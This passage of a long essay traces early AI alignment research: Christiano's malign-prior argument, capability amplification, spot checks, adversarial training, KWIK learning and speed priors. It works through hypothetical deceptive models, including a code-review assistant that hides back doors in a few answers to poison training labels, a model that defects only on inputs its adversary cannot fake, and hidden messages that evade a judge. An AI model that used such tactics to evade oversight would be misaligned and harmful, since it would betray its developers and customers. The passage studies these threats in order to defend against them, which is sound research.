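Christiano conceded most of this. He agreed that, for now, the problem was likely to be a "deal-breaker" for any attempt to analyse any AI formally. He also accepted that UDT might fix some possible problems, but wrote that something like the universal prior still played a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function.

The concession is important because a proof that an AI is safe has to assume something about how the AI forms beliefs, and a natural assumption is that it does about as well as some ideal reasoner. If that ideal reasoner is malign, proving that the AI comes close to it does not show that the AI is safe. But a gap in every available proof is not evidence that real systems will fail, and Christiano did not say that they would.

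Christiano thought they still disagreed about how severe the problem was and how likely it was to disappear once people understood the subject better. He doubted that this disagreement was "action-relevant", because both of them probably regarded the problem as a pain point for current theory. People who agree that a system lacks a safety proof can set out to find one even if they disagree about whether the system would fail. The disagreement would matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to build the system without a proof.

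Not everyone in the thread thought the subject was worth the trouble. One commenter asked whether it wasn't more metaphysics than actual AI.

### Why the AI cannot just ignore simulations

A reader who came to the thread years later could not see how the attack on value learning was supposed to work. The reader argued that Mu can interfere only with the copies of the AI inside its own simulation. If every copy behaves as if it were outside the simulation, the simulated copies will learn corrupted values, but the AI in the real world should learn the right ones. Mu cannot influence that AI if it refuses to think about Mu or gives simulation hypotheses little weight. The reader wondered whether the argument assumed that any method of learning a utility function must rely on something like the unfiltered universal prior, or whether an AI that is unsure of its values cannot dismiss the simulation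 at the outset, since the simulators might turn out to be what it cares about.

The answer was that deliberately filtering out simulation hypotheses seems quite difficult, because it is unclear how to specify them. The reader had overlooked that the approach requires a formal definition of what to filter, and accepted the answer at once.

Malign programs differ from the honest one in that somebody in them picks the data in order to affect a decision in another universe. This is hard to filter for because it is a fact about motives, which a program's code does not label. A filter that rejected programs for simulating a universe, containing intelligent agents, or letting agents influence the data would also reject the honest program. That program simulates a universe containing the user, where people decide where to point a camera and what to do in front of it. Designers could train a system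 to recognize the malign motives, but it would have to learn the distinction from examples, and so by induction.

Even a filter that worked might weaken the inductor. In a later discussion of the same problem, one participant pointed out that an inductor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its resources very badly, since it was meant to be as smart as those resources allow. Deleting the malign hypotheses leaves it dumber still, and so less able to compete with systems whose builders did not filter them. The reply was that a weaker but honest inductor is at least easier to make safe by other means, such as having it act only when its confidence passes a threshold.

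Some people would rather have the AI defy the simulators than filter them out. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one commenter argued that simulators will bother to invade an agent's prior only if the agent would give in to them. An agent that is certain to refuse can therefore infer that it is probably not in their simulation, much as someone who never pays ransoms has less reason to fear kidnappers. This goes further than the UDT escape, because the agent's policy changes what it believes about where it is as well as what it does. The other side replied that a decision theory needs a model of the situation before it can choose anything, and building that model requires a prior, which might itself be malign. An AI deceived by a muman would not recognize a threat to refuse, because it would believe it was looking at the person whose values it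 was built to serve.

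## Why amplification needed a benign learner

Malign induction was a gap in the theory, as Christiano and Kosoy had agreed, and it also threatened Christiano's plan for building safe AI. Under that plan, people would train a series of AI systems, using each one to help train the next, so a single malign system could corrupt all its successors.

Christiano wanted the plan to work with whatever methods produced the most capable AI. In a set of slides, Christiano (2017) explained that if a method has no aligned version, its users have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. Society then faces a legal and political problem, whose difficulty depends on how close the aligned systems came to matching the unaligned ones. Christiano published code for an explicit version of the plan, which he called ALBA. In the accompanying notes, *alba*, he described the system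 as theoretical and acknowledged several deal-breaking problems. He ran the code with mocked-up AI capabilities, mainly to specify precisely how the parts would fit together.

### A person with thousands of assistants

A machine learning system needs something to score its output. Training it to copy human answers limits it to human ability, and rewarding answers that look good to people limits it to human judgement. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people can't follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject whatever they don't understand and give up much of what AI could do.

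Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) proposes a way to get better answers without first defining what makes an answer good. A person gets a question, a time limit and an assistant, A, which they can consult as often as they like. The person's reply counts as the answer of a new, slower system, A⁺. In the post's example, the person has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The assistant can't answer that question, but it can tell the person that solubility means how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person compares the two figures and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

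Christiano had longer jobs in mind, with a day for the person and one second for each run of the assistant. The combined system is then far too slow to serve as the assistant in another round. If the person asked a thousand questions and each took a day to answer, a single reply would use up a thousand days of work. Christiano therefore added a training step, later called distillation, which produces a fast model that imitates the slow system. The full loop is:

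1. A person answers a set of questions by consulting many copies of the current assistant.
2. The questions and answers become training data.
3. A learning algorithm searches for a model that gives the same answers quickly.
4. That model becomes the new assistant, and the person moves on to harder questions.

In another version, the person and the assistants score the model's answers instead of supplying their own. They don't have to score every answer. In March 2017 Christiano gave a sample budget in which they score one run in 10,000 and each scoring costs as much as 1,000 runs, which adds 10 per cent to the cost of training. He allowed another 10 per cent for other safety measures and said he would be happy with a total of 20 per cent.

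### The inductive claim

Christiano used mathematical induction to argue that every system in the series would be safe. In such an argument, a property that holds at the start and survives each step holds throughout. The person at the start is benign, and a benign person who consults benign assistants makes a benign overseer. If training on a benign overseer's answers always produces a benign model, the next assistant is benign too, and so is every assistant after it.

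He had not formalized either step and was not sure that anyone could do so completely. He also warned that if each system is benign only with high probability, the chance of failure might grow exponentially with each round. Suppose each of the overseer's answers relies on 100 calls to the assistant, and each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong. Then up to 1 in 100 of the overseer's answers may be bad. If the next model is no more reliable, and the next overseer also makes 100 calls, the upper limit on bad answers rises to 100 per cent, so there is no longer any guarantee.

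A standard fix for accidental errors is to ask several copies of a model and take the majority answer. If three copies make mistakes independently, each once in 10,000 times, the majority is wrong about three times in 100 million. But three copies of the same malign model might all give the same wrong answer on purpose.

The universal prior matters to the training step because the learner is an inductor, which predicts the overseer's answers to new questions from the answers it has already seen. With unlimited computing power, one might simply use Solomonoff induction. If Christiano's argument is right, that learner would be malign, and the training of a powerful AI is just the kind of important decision that simulated agents would look for. A practical learner can't run those agents' universe, but one of the models it finds might be a daemon, an optimizer with its own goals that arises inside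 another system's search. The daemon would fit the data because the search would otherwise discard it. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano named "benign induction" as a research topic alongside amplification and robustness.

Better training data does not remove this danger. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano distinguished two arguments that alignment is hard. One is that people have no test for whether an AI did the right thing. The other is that, even if they know what is right, they may be unable to tell an AI that will do it from one that won't. Amplification is an attempt to supply the missing test. Daniel Ziegler, who has run experiments on making AI systems reliable, makes the same distinction in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Ziegler says a system with a perfect training signal can still play along throughout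 training and then fail.

### Two rounds with a malign model

Suppose a company uses the loop to train an assistant that checks code for security flaws. In the first round, a reviewer labels 10,000 short pieces of code safe or unsafe without help. The learner finds a model that matches all of these labels and another 1,000 that the reviewer kept back as a test. An honest model would match the labels because it reports the flaws it finds. A model with the goal of gaining access to the company's customers would also match them, because the learner would have discarded it for a wrong answer. Suppose the learner has picked this second model.

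In the second round, the reviewer labels 1,000 large programs, each made up of 100 pieces. The reviewer asks the model about every piece, which takes 100,000 calls, and labels a program safe if all its pieces pass. The model answers honestly in all but ten calls. In each of those ten, it passes a piece of a different program that contains a back door that will let it in later. The model has lied in one of every 10,000 calls, but if those ten programs have no other flaws, one in every 100 labels is wrong.

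Those labels are the training data for the next model. Even a perfectly benign learner would now learn from them that code with this sort of back door is safe. Testing does not reveal the problem either, because the company compares the new model with the reviewer working with the old one, and both call the back-doored code safe. The overseer in the second round was supposed to catch more mistakes than an unaided person, but all of its extra ability came from the malign model.

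Christiano described a similar problem in a more efficient version of the scheme, which continuously trains a single model that also helps score its own answers. The model might manipulate the scores in a way that rewards further manipulation. He suggested having the person sometimes work alone or consult an older copy of the model. In the example, a reviewer working alone might recognize the back doors, but would first have to find those ten pieces among the 100,000.

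He also hoped that amplification would make systems harder to trick. An overseer might have a weakness, such as a phrase that reliably confuses them. If each copy of the assistant sees only a small piece of the input, an attacker will find it harder to show any copy the whole phrase. But he noted that this could remove only weaknesses that came from the overseer, not those that came from the learning process.

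In March 2017 Christiano estimated a chance, perhaps as high as 50 per cent, that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art systems of the kind he had in mind. He considered the largest technical uncertainty to be whether anyone could make training robust enough to avoid malign behaviour.

### Questions without an answer sheet

The loop also had to compete with less careful methods. How it could do so is easiest to see for learning problems, which are tasks whose answers someone can score with little labour. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's project on machine learning, set the limit at roughly two weeks of labour per answer. Recognizing a cat in a photograph is a learning problem, but laying out a city better than any human planner could is one only if someone will spend billions of dollars building the proposed layouts to see which ones work.

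People nevertheless do well on some non-learning problems. Astronomers make sound judgements about distant galaxies that nobody can visit to check, using rules of reasoning that have worked on questions closer to home. A developer could look for such rules by brute search, testing vast numbers of programs on small tasks with known answers and hoping that the best ones also work on large tasks. If the search is Solomonoff induction, it may find Christiano's simulated agents, who predict well because they have good general rules of reasoning, but who also bring their own motives.

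A model trained only to match its overseer's answers may be unable to compete with one chosen for predicting results. Imagine two companies that forecast the effects of new drugs over thirty years. One trains its model on the judgements of a doctor with many assistants, and the model becomes about as accurate as the doctor. The other searches for any program that predicts the results of thousands of short trials, and finds one that has worked out a great deal of biology. That program's long-range forecasts might be far better until it has a reason to distort one. A customer who compared track records would choose the second company.

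Amplification was supposed to narrow this gap, since a person with many assistants can break a question that nobody can score into parts that the assistants can handle. Nobody knew how far this would go. *Capability amplification* asks whether a group of people who have never encountered calculus, and who work for one day each, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. One day may be too short for any of them to learn the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who must still write correct sentences about it. Christiano used the term "obstruction" for a limit that no amount of amplification can cross, and wanted researchers to look for obstructions and ways around them at the same time.

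Taylor pressed the point in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, a 2017 assessment written after leaving MIRI. Taylor argued that ALBA could match only the part of a rival's ability that comes from learning with feedback. That part includes recognizing objects but not philosophy, where people can give feedback but need some other way of thinking to work out what it should be. A rival might also get its ability from a design that copies the human brain, from evolution in one large simulated world, or from a better theory of reasoning, and ALBA would have no equivalent to these.

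Christiano replied that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI at the time, which made it more urgent and easier to study. He also thought it posed a much harder safety problem than the other techniques, and he kept running into it when he tried to analyse the alternatives, including evolution. These are good reasons to work on learning first, but they do not show that a system restricted to safe learning would be competitive, which was the goal Christiano had set in his slides.

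### Spot checks by a stronger overseer

The simplest protection was for the overseer to check some of the model's work. The overseer in each round is a person working with many copies of the previous assistant, so it should be more capable than the model it is training and able to catch mistakes and tricks that the person alone would miss.

An overseer more capable than the AI might still be unable to evaluate its work. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Taylor, gives the example of an AI that writes stories for a human judge. The AI can copy a passage from an obscure book more easily than the judge can find the source. It might also use little computation to hide a secret message in the story, while detecting the message would take exponentially more. Taylor and Christiano called the search for a solution "informed oversight". One idea was to train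 the AI to produce, along with each story, a report that helps the judge evaluate it.

Checks work well against a model that misbehaves often. At the rate in Christiano's sample budget, one check per 10,000 actions, a model that misbehaves 50,000 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of being caught at least once, but a model that misbehaves only once has a 99.99 per cent chance of escaping detection. A check that comes after the model has acted may also be too late.

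Developers also can't check a model thoroughly during training and then stop checking. Christiano points out in *Handling adversarial errors* that some features of the real world will always be missing from the training data, so nobody can realistically declare a model safe from then on. The usual answer is to keep training the model while it is in use so that it learns from each new mistake, which is fine when people can tolerate the mistakes.

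### Searching for the fatal input

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) deals with mistakes that would be unacceptable even once. During training, a judge looks at records of what the model saw and did, including made-up ones, and marks some as catastrophic. A record counts as catastrophic only if it shows a terrible decision in a situation that the model could reasonably have been expected to handle. Once the model is in use, it has no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure. For a powerful model, Christiano wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the model.

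With unlimited computing power, developers could prevent catastrophes by running the model in every possible situation before each real use. If any run ended in catastrophe, they would add it to the training data with a penalty and start again. If the model is a competent learner, this process eventually stops, because the number of corrections is limited by the time the model needs to learn to avoid catastrophes. It would also catch a treacherous model, since the search would include the situation in which the model plans to defect. But the number of situations grows exponentially with their length. An input of only 300 bits can take about 2 × 10^90 different values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

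Christiano's practical substitute was adversarial training. A second AI, the adversary, invents situations meant to make the model cause a catastrophe. The adversary is rewarded when it succeeds, and the model learns from the failure. After the adversary has failed several times in a row, the model starts real work, in the hope that real situations will be no more likely to provoke a catastrophe than the adversary's were.

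A model could defeat adversarial training by defecting only when its input contains a sign that the adversary can't fake, such as the prime factors of a certain enormous number. An adversary that can't factor the number will never produce that input, but somebody might publish the factors years later. Christiano thought that adversarial training had serious problems and could not work alone, but that developers could probably combine it with other techniques.

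One reader questioned his assumption that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe whatever happens. A disaster might occur no matter what the model does, and if the judge looked only at outcomes, no model could then pass. So the judge has to ask whether the model's actions knowably led to the disaster. Another reader doubted that such training was needed, since even a fairly weak AI that accepted human correction would know enough to avoid catastrophes. That may be so, but it assumes an AI with good intentions, which the training step had to produce.

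Researchers at MIRI tried to turn the idea into theorems. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post, sets out conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, and concedes that they seem hard to meet. The agent needs an at least partly correct hypothesis about where the catastrophes lie, and a training phase in which failures do no harm. If the AI can break out of its training simulation, the training phase is dangerous. In *Online learning 3*, Taylor and Ryan Carey took up a harder version of the problem, in which an adversary chooses the examples. They point out that the standard guarantees, such as Hutter's bound on losses, often allow a total loss proportional to the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

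A later experiment gives some idea of how well adversarial training works in practice. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues trained a filter to block passages of fiction in which someone gets hurt, and paid contractors to find passages that slipped through. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find one, from 13 to 26 minutes with a special software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. They could still find failures in under an hour, and nothing suggests that the filter was trying to hide them.

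### Learners that decline to answer

The remaining remedy was a learner that detects when its data do not settle a question and defers to a person. Taylor's 2016 talk explains this using KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, an existing method that works like a game. The learner receives a series of examples, such as photographs, and for each one it outputs either the probability that a person would call it a cat or "don't know". It loses if a probability is off by more than a fixed margin, and it receives a person's label whenever it outputs "don't know". The aim is to never lose while requesting only a limited number of labels.

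A good strategy for the learner is to keep every hypothesis that has fitted the data so far, answer when they all roughly agree, and otherwise ask a person for the label. Suppose there are eight hypotheses, one of them is correct, and people never mislabel anything. Each label the learner asks for rules out at least one hypothesis, so it asks at most seven times and never gives a wrong answer. When labels are partly random, it needs to ask more often.

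KWIK learning can handle hypotheses that behave well until it matters. Suppose seven of the eight hypotheses are malign and match the correct one until a single decisive question, when all seven give the same false answer. A weighted vote like Solomonoff's would follow the majority. The KWIK learner detects the disagreement, queries the person, and drops the seven. Nobody has to know in advance which hypotheses are malign or when they will give a false answer. Taylor regarded KWIK learning as an especially clean, though impractical, demonstration that a person could safely oversee far more work than they could do.

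The method is impractical because it needs a small set of hypotheses, or a very simple family such as linear rules with few variables. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and in the worst case the learner could have to ask another question for each one. It could save time by ignoring hypotheses with little weight, but if Christiano was right about the universal prior, the honest hypothesis might have little weight too, as in the earlier example where the agents lead by 33 bits. If the learner took account of every hypothesis with at least that much weight, it would have to include a great many others, and their disagreements might mean it hardly ever answered.

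KWIK learning also assumes that the correct hypothesis is in the set, which is unrealistic, according to MIRI's talk, for a learner smaller than the world it lives in. If the correct hypothesis is missing, all the others may agree on a wrong answer, and then the learner won't ask. Taylor was working on a weaker assumption, that the learner's prior gives each hypothesis at least 1/k of the probability that some better, unknown prior would give it. Early results suggested that a learner could then do well while avoiding catastrophes, at least in some simple settings. For the honest hypothesis in the 33-bit example, k would have to be in the billions.

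A related proposal was to make the learner err on the safe side. MIRI's agenda for machine learning, Taylor (2016), called this the problem of "conservative concepts". A robot that makes sandwiches might reject anything unlike the sandwiches it had seen, turning down some good ones to avoid ever serving a poisonous one. This guards against strange answers but not against the reviewer's malign model, which answered "safe", the most common label in its training data.

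## Early 2017: attempts to make induction benign

Learners that decline to answer, or that err on the safe side, still contain malign hypotheses and only limit the damage these can do. Taylor also asked whether one could repair the inductor itself so that these hypotheses no longer controlled its predictions. Taylor discussed this in a short forum post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, which came out of conversations with Christiano and two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Andrew Critch. MIRI (2017) listed the post as new in its 15 March newsletter. Taylor takes it as settled that the universal prior is malign and goes through possible repairs, most of which run into a new problem.

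### Reading a year's thought in advance

In Taylor's test case, some people build an inductor and give it a string of bits, x, from a sensor. Someone then sits in a sealed room, thinks for a year and writes down a conclusion, which the inductor receives as its next bits. x contains enough information to work out that the next bits will come from this person. If the inductor predicts well, its builders can read the conclusion a year early.

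Taylor doubted that this was the best way to use an inductor, but the example shows the danger clearly. The owners act on the predicted text at once, and the real text arrives a year later, too late to correct them. The task also resembles the learner's task in amplification. If the owners use Solomonoff induction and Christiano is right, they may get an essay in which simulated agents urge them to run a certain program.

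### An inductor that knows it is one

The simulated agents have an advantage because they make the anthropic update, which means reasoning about which strings people are likely to feed to an inductor. Solomonoff induction can't make this update because its hypotheses are programs that print strings, and nothing in the method represents the fact that an inductor is reading them. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth calls this unreasonable, since anything that makes inferences about our universe is also part of it, and thinks the mistake makes Christiano's argument somewhat more credible.

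Naturalized induction, a theory MIRI still lacked of reasoners that are part of the world they predict, would correct the mistake. A naturalized inductor would know that it was a physical machine running certain code. It could consider where in the universe machines with that code receive x, and what they receive next. Taylor suggested that this might remove the agents' advantage.

In the earlier example with invented bit counts, the honest hypothesis needed 150 bits and lost to the agents' 117. If a naturalized inductor could start, as the agents do, from a short list of sensors that inform decisions, the honest hypothesis would need only about 10 bits and would win by about 107.

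However, nobody had a naturalized inductor. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Naturalized Induction*, researchers would have to work out the limitations of Solomonoff's method just to define the problem formally. Taylor could still ask what a good naturalized inductor would predict about the person in the room.

### Simulation warfare

Alien civilizations could spend part of their resources guessing what x might be. They would build naturalized inductors, feed each one a guess, and follow it with bits chosen to let them take over the owners' system if the owners' inductor predicted those bits. The bits might encode a manipulative message, for example. Taylor called this simulation warfare. If the aliens guessed well, they would have built most of the inductors that ever receive x.

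Suppose 100 inductors run the same code and have received the same x. One is on Earth, where the person in the room will write that the town should build a dam. Aliens built the other 99, and will follow x with instructions for running a certain program. The inductor on Earth can work out that all 100 exist, but not which one it is. It therefore gives a probability of 1 per cent to being each of them, and predicts the aliens' instructions with a probability of 99 per cent.

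The arithmetic is the same as in Kosoy's example of an AI that may be one of Mu's copies, and again only the machine on Earth is wrong. A year later, the text about the dam rules out every alien hypothesis at once, but by then the owners had already run the program, on the first day.

The intended fix causes this version of the problem, because a naturalized inductor counts machines like itself, unlike a Solomonoff inductor. The attackers' task is also easier in some ways, because they can build their machines in the same universe as the people they want to influence. They no longer have to live inside a short program or work out which of their actions affect its output.

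The aliens have to guess the recording x, and the forecast depends on how well they guess. Suppose that, across the universe, civilizations like ours build ten million inductors for their own use and aliens build a billion as traps. If the aliens' guesses follow the same statistics as real recordings, there are about 100 traps for every genuine inductor that receives a given x. If their guesses match real recordings a thousand times less often than that, genuine inductors outnumber traps by ten to one and contribute about 91 per cent of the forecast. Adding coin tosses to the recording would not obviously protect an inductor's owners. Aliens can toss coins too, so traps and genuine inductors with that exact recording would become rarer in the same proportion.

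The aliens have an obvious motive. Yudkowsky had pointed out on Arbital a year earlier that a distant superintelligence might gain control of everything that AIs like ours could ever reach by using far fewer resources. Unless an AI was meant to act entirely on its own, Yudkowsky recommended trying to keep it from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, and hoped for safeguards that would raise an alarm if it did. That advice is hard to follow with a naturalized inductor, which is supposed to consider everything in the universe that might be supplying its data.

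### Zoos

Taylor thought it plausible that there was some way to tell that the aliens' simulated people were "not real", in which case an inductor could leave them out of the count.

The aliens could then use real planets. They could fill some of the many galaxies with what Taylor called zoos, planets like those where life evolves naturally. People on such a planet would build an inductor and put someone in a sealed room, and the aliens would use nanobots (microscopic robots) to influence what that person said. The person, the room and the inductor would all be physical, so a test for simulations would not exclude them. On most physical Earths, the inductor would receive bits that aliens had chosen just when those bits mattered for an important decision.

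Building a planet presumably takes far more resources than running a simulation, so there would be fewer zoos than there might have been simulations. But nine zoos for every natural Earth would be enough to give the aliens' message a probability of 90 per cent.

### Weighting inductors by importance

Even so, the inhabitants of a natural Earth may go on to shape a large part of the universe, while a single zoo will probably affect much less. Taylor therefore considered an inductor that gives more weight to machines whose predictions guide decisions with large effects. If the natural Earth counts for 10,000 and each of 99 zoos counts for one, the natural Earth gets 99 per cent of the weight.

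The designers of this inductor need a measure of importance. Taylor suggests, for example, that some regions of space may be more habitable for humans than others, so inductors near those regions should count for more. If the measure is wrong, aliens can exploit the error by giving their zoos access to regions that it overrates. If it were based on volume, for instance, they could use vast stretches of empty space that nobody wants. Once each of the 99 zoos also scores 10,000, the natural Earth's share is back to 1 per cent.

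The designers would have to know which parts of the universe matter before doing any induction, but they would normally need induction to find out. Taylor was pessimistic about this and reported that Christiano was too. Taylor compared the problem to acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate act on predictions of what the others will do. Trading with aliens in this way may be a bad idea before you know which regions and resources you value.

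One commenter, probably Kosoy, replied that an agent with the correct utility function needs no separate measure of importance, but that aliens can corrupt the process by which an AI learns that function. Kosoy had made much the same reply in the discussion of Mu.

### Charging for computation

Taylor thought that predicting a person well should not require thinking about aliens. An ideal weighting by importance should give the ordinary answer, and a simpler rule might too. Christiano had suggested something like the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. A hypothesis about a zoo includes the large universe around the sealed room, so this prior would penalize it for the extra computation.

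Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed a variant that gives each program p that prints the data a weight of

2^(−length of p) / (number of steps p takes to print the data).

Doubling a program's running time therefore lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. All strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. Unlike the universal prior, this prior is computable, although computing it can take doubly exponential time. Filan and colleagues also proved that it predicts well when the source of the data is fast to compute. If that source is deterministic, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the amount of data, whereas for Solomonoff induction it has a fixed limit.

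In an example with invented numbers, the penalty works as Christiano hoped against a program that simulates a universe full of zoos, but fails against one that only reasons about zoos.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Bits charged for time | Total under the speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates a universe with zoos | 200 | 10^60 | 199 | 399 |
| Models the person in the room | 300 | 10^15 | 50 | 350 |
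| Reasons abstractly about zoos | 220 | 10^18 | 60 | 280 |

The universal prior counts only length, so it favors the simulated universe over the model of the person by 100 bits. The speed prior instead favors the model of the person by 49 bits, but it favors the program that reasons abstractly over the model of the person by 70 bits.

Taylor expected the speed prior to fail, at least as a repair for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because a program can estimate the probability that Earth is in a zoo without representing the universe explicitly, just as a person can wonder about it without simulating a galaxy. Taylor had in mind a program that applies something like a logical inductor to the laws of physics. Such a program could be both short and fast. Logical inductors, which MIRI had recently invented, are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market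 among traders, each of which is a program. Taylor was less sure how such a hypothesis would fit into a naturalized inductor, but thought it would be "pretty weird" if combining naturalized induction with a speed penalty solved the problem.

A reader objected in the comments that the abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they had written, and could not see how an Earth where aliens control the bits could have more weight than one where they don't. The reader suggested that each zoo with easily described aliens might have about as much weight as the real Earth, so that together the zoos would have far more. That would require many zoos if each is harder to describe than the real Earth. If each took ten more bits, 1,024 zoos would be needed just to match the real Earth's weight.

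Nobody in the thread answered. One possible reply is that the program need not be right about any actual aliens. It keeps its weight by predicting the earlier data, and at the decisive moment its guess about what aliens would write becomes the forecast. The guess must still be good enough to fool the owners, and composing such a message could take a lot of computation. The speed prior's penalty for this is small, since running a thousand times as many steps adds only ten bits. The reader was still right that Taylor had not shown how much computation abstract reasoning would need, or that the amount would be small enough.

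Christiano and Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, developed a stronger argument in 2019 in comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. That paper proposes an AI that works inside a sealed box and favours fast models of the world. Suppose the exact laws of physics take 500 bits to write down, but an approximation that runs fast enough to be useful takes 5,000. A program that contains the approximation needs all 5,000 bits. A program that contains a civilization of scientists needs only enough bits to specify a short set of laws, because the scientists work out the approximation themselves. Even if their work took 10^100 steps, the speed prior would add a penalty of only 332 bits.

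An honest program could save bits in the same way, by doing science solely to make good predictions. But then the best hypothesis is again a reasoner that pursues goals, and its goals may not be the user's. Dai also noted that attackers whose world has less computing power than ours might have to repeat much of our physics, chemistry and biology before they could predict anything here. The proposal's author could not rule out that such agents would dominate the design, and put the chance at perhaps one in five.

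A fixed time limit is a simpler alternative to a penalty that grows with running time. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant suggests reasoning about an inductor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and says it keeps close equivalents of Solomonoff's main guarantees. With a limit of 10^20 steps, it would exclude the simulated universe in the table but keep the program that reasons about zoos.

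### Networks with and without shared weights

Taylor extended the problem to convolutional neural networks large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. A neural network computes its output in layers, using numbers called weights, which are learned in training. A convolutional network uses the same few weights at every point of an image. The Game of Life similarly applies one rule to every cell, based on the cell and its eight neighbours, so a large convolutional network could compute the game step by step.

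Christiano thought that networks without weight sharing were probably benign. In a simplified example, a network simulates a grid of a million cells for 1,000 steps, using one layer per step and nine weights per cell. It needs 9,000 weights if all the cells in a layer share them, but nine billion if nothing is shared, and training has to set each one correctly. A program can repeat an instruction a billion times without getting any longer, but a network that shares nothing needs separate weights for every repetition. Taylor described this as something like a severe penalty on extra computation.

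Too severe a penalty would make an inductor useless. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a later post about using such penalties to make AI systems safer, points out that a strong enough bias towards speed produces a lookup table that memorizes everything. Such a table has no plans, but it also can't predict a text that the person in the room has yet to write, because it has no entry for it. To predict that text, an inductor needs general, reusable rules, and reusing rules also allows a simulated world to have a short description.

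Christiano's remark was a judgement, and the post contains no proof of it. Taylor suggested looking more closely at networks without weight sharing, to see whether the reason they seem benign might also apply to some networks that share weights.

### Acting well while malign hypotheses remain

The commenter who was probably Kosoy proposed a different, two-tier approach, which accepts that malign hypotheses will keep some of their weight. First, the designers make sure that the correct hypothesis ends up with a probability in the same range as the malign ones. Then they make the AI act sensibly while it is still unsure which hypothesis is correct.

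The designers could raise the weight of the correct hypothesis by letting programs refer to the AI's own source code without becoming much longer. A program could then locate the AI's data by finding where and when that code is running, which would be much shorter than describing a camera from scratch. The designers might also supply models of physics in a similar way, or even the AI's "bridge rules", which connect physical events to what it observes. The commenter saw this as an indirect way to get something like the anthropic update without having to define it.

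The correct hypothesis only needs enough weight for the AI to take it into account. If these measures cut the number of bits needed to locate the camera from 150 to 120, the agents in the earlier example, at 117 bits, would still have a three-bit advantage, but their odds would fall from 8.6 billion:1 to 8:1. A search for the inductor's code would also find the inductors in zoos, which run the same code, but even at odds of 99:1 the correct hypothesis would have enough weight.

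The AI then has to learn what its teacher wants without trusting predictions on which the hypotheses disagree. The malign hypotheses can't disagree with the correct one all the time, because they lose weight with each wrong prediction about the teacher. Attackers would presumably wait until late to diverge, so watching the teacher for a long time would not expose them. The commenter suggested using inverse reinforcement learning but heavily discounting the times when the AI is uncertain what the teacher will do. The AI might then learn the teacher's instrumental goals (the things the teacher wants as a means to something else) for the period in which its predictions are reliable.

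In the earlier example of the woman who runs a hospital, both hypotheses might predict that she will spend the next five years raising money, hiring nurses and keeping the power on. Their predictions differ for the sixth year, when a muman would reveal its real aims. The AI would give the sixth year little weight and help her with all three tasks, which she needs done whatever her final goals are.

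This works only if the correct hypothesis has enough weight for the disagreement to make the AI noticeably uncertain. At odds of 8.6 billion to one, the AI would be practically certain about the sixth year too, and would have no reason to discount it.

A reply in the thread compared the approach to KWIK learning, in which a learner outputs "don't know" when its hypotheses disagree. It called the approach decent if one is content to learn only instrumental goals and uses a bootstrapping procedure such as amplification. The commenter agreed that both methods handle uncertainty cautiously. But a KWIK learner can ask a person for the answer, which doesn't work when an AI has to predict what its teacher will do in six years, because nobody can tell it that yet.

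Taylor had recently described another way to act under unresolved disagreement in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, which MIRI listed as new in February 2017. In its example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people with different priors can't agree which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue. If 60 per cent of all panels absorb green light, an AI that doesn't know its user's opinion can spend 60 per cent of the user's budget on green-absorbing panels and the rest on blue-absorbing ones. A user who buys 1 per cent of the panels this way gets 1 per cent of the energy whichever colour the sun turns, and so loses no power relative to other people.

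For this, the AI doesn't need a good prior, only an estimate of the priors its competitors act on. Taylor extended the idea to preferences about which parts of the universe are best to colonize. An AI could match a rival's view of which regions matter without settling the question that had made weighting by importance fail. But the method only works if bets can be divided, as when a buyer splits a budget between two kinds of panel. The owners of the inductor can't divide theirs, because they either run the program in the predicted text or don't.

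Caution has a serious drawback for them. Honest and malign hypotheses would diverge on predictions such as what the person will write in a year. An inductor that withheld these predictions would protect its owners from the aliens' message, but the owners would have to wait the year to read what the person actually writes.

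## Early 2017: whether ideal agents would contain hostile subagents

Solomonoff induction can't avoid malign hypotheses, because it runs every program. A better reasoner that chose what to think about might have no reason to consider them. Taylor discussed this possibility in two forum posts, which LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates to 11 and 23 February 2017. In the first, Taylor argued that an ideal agent would be safe, but retracted much of that claim in the second.

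Both posts are about daemons, optimizers with their own goals that arise inside another system. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* lists some conditions that would keep a system free of them. The optimization might be too weak to produce any, or might search a space of solutions too restricted to contain any, such as small, simple neural networks. Both conditions limit what the system can do, whereas Taylor asked about an agent that reasons as well as possible with the computing power it has.

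### Asking aliens for a rocket

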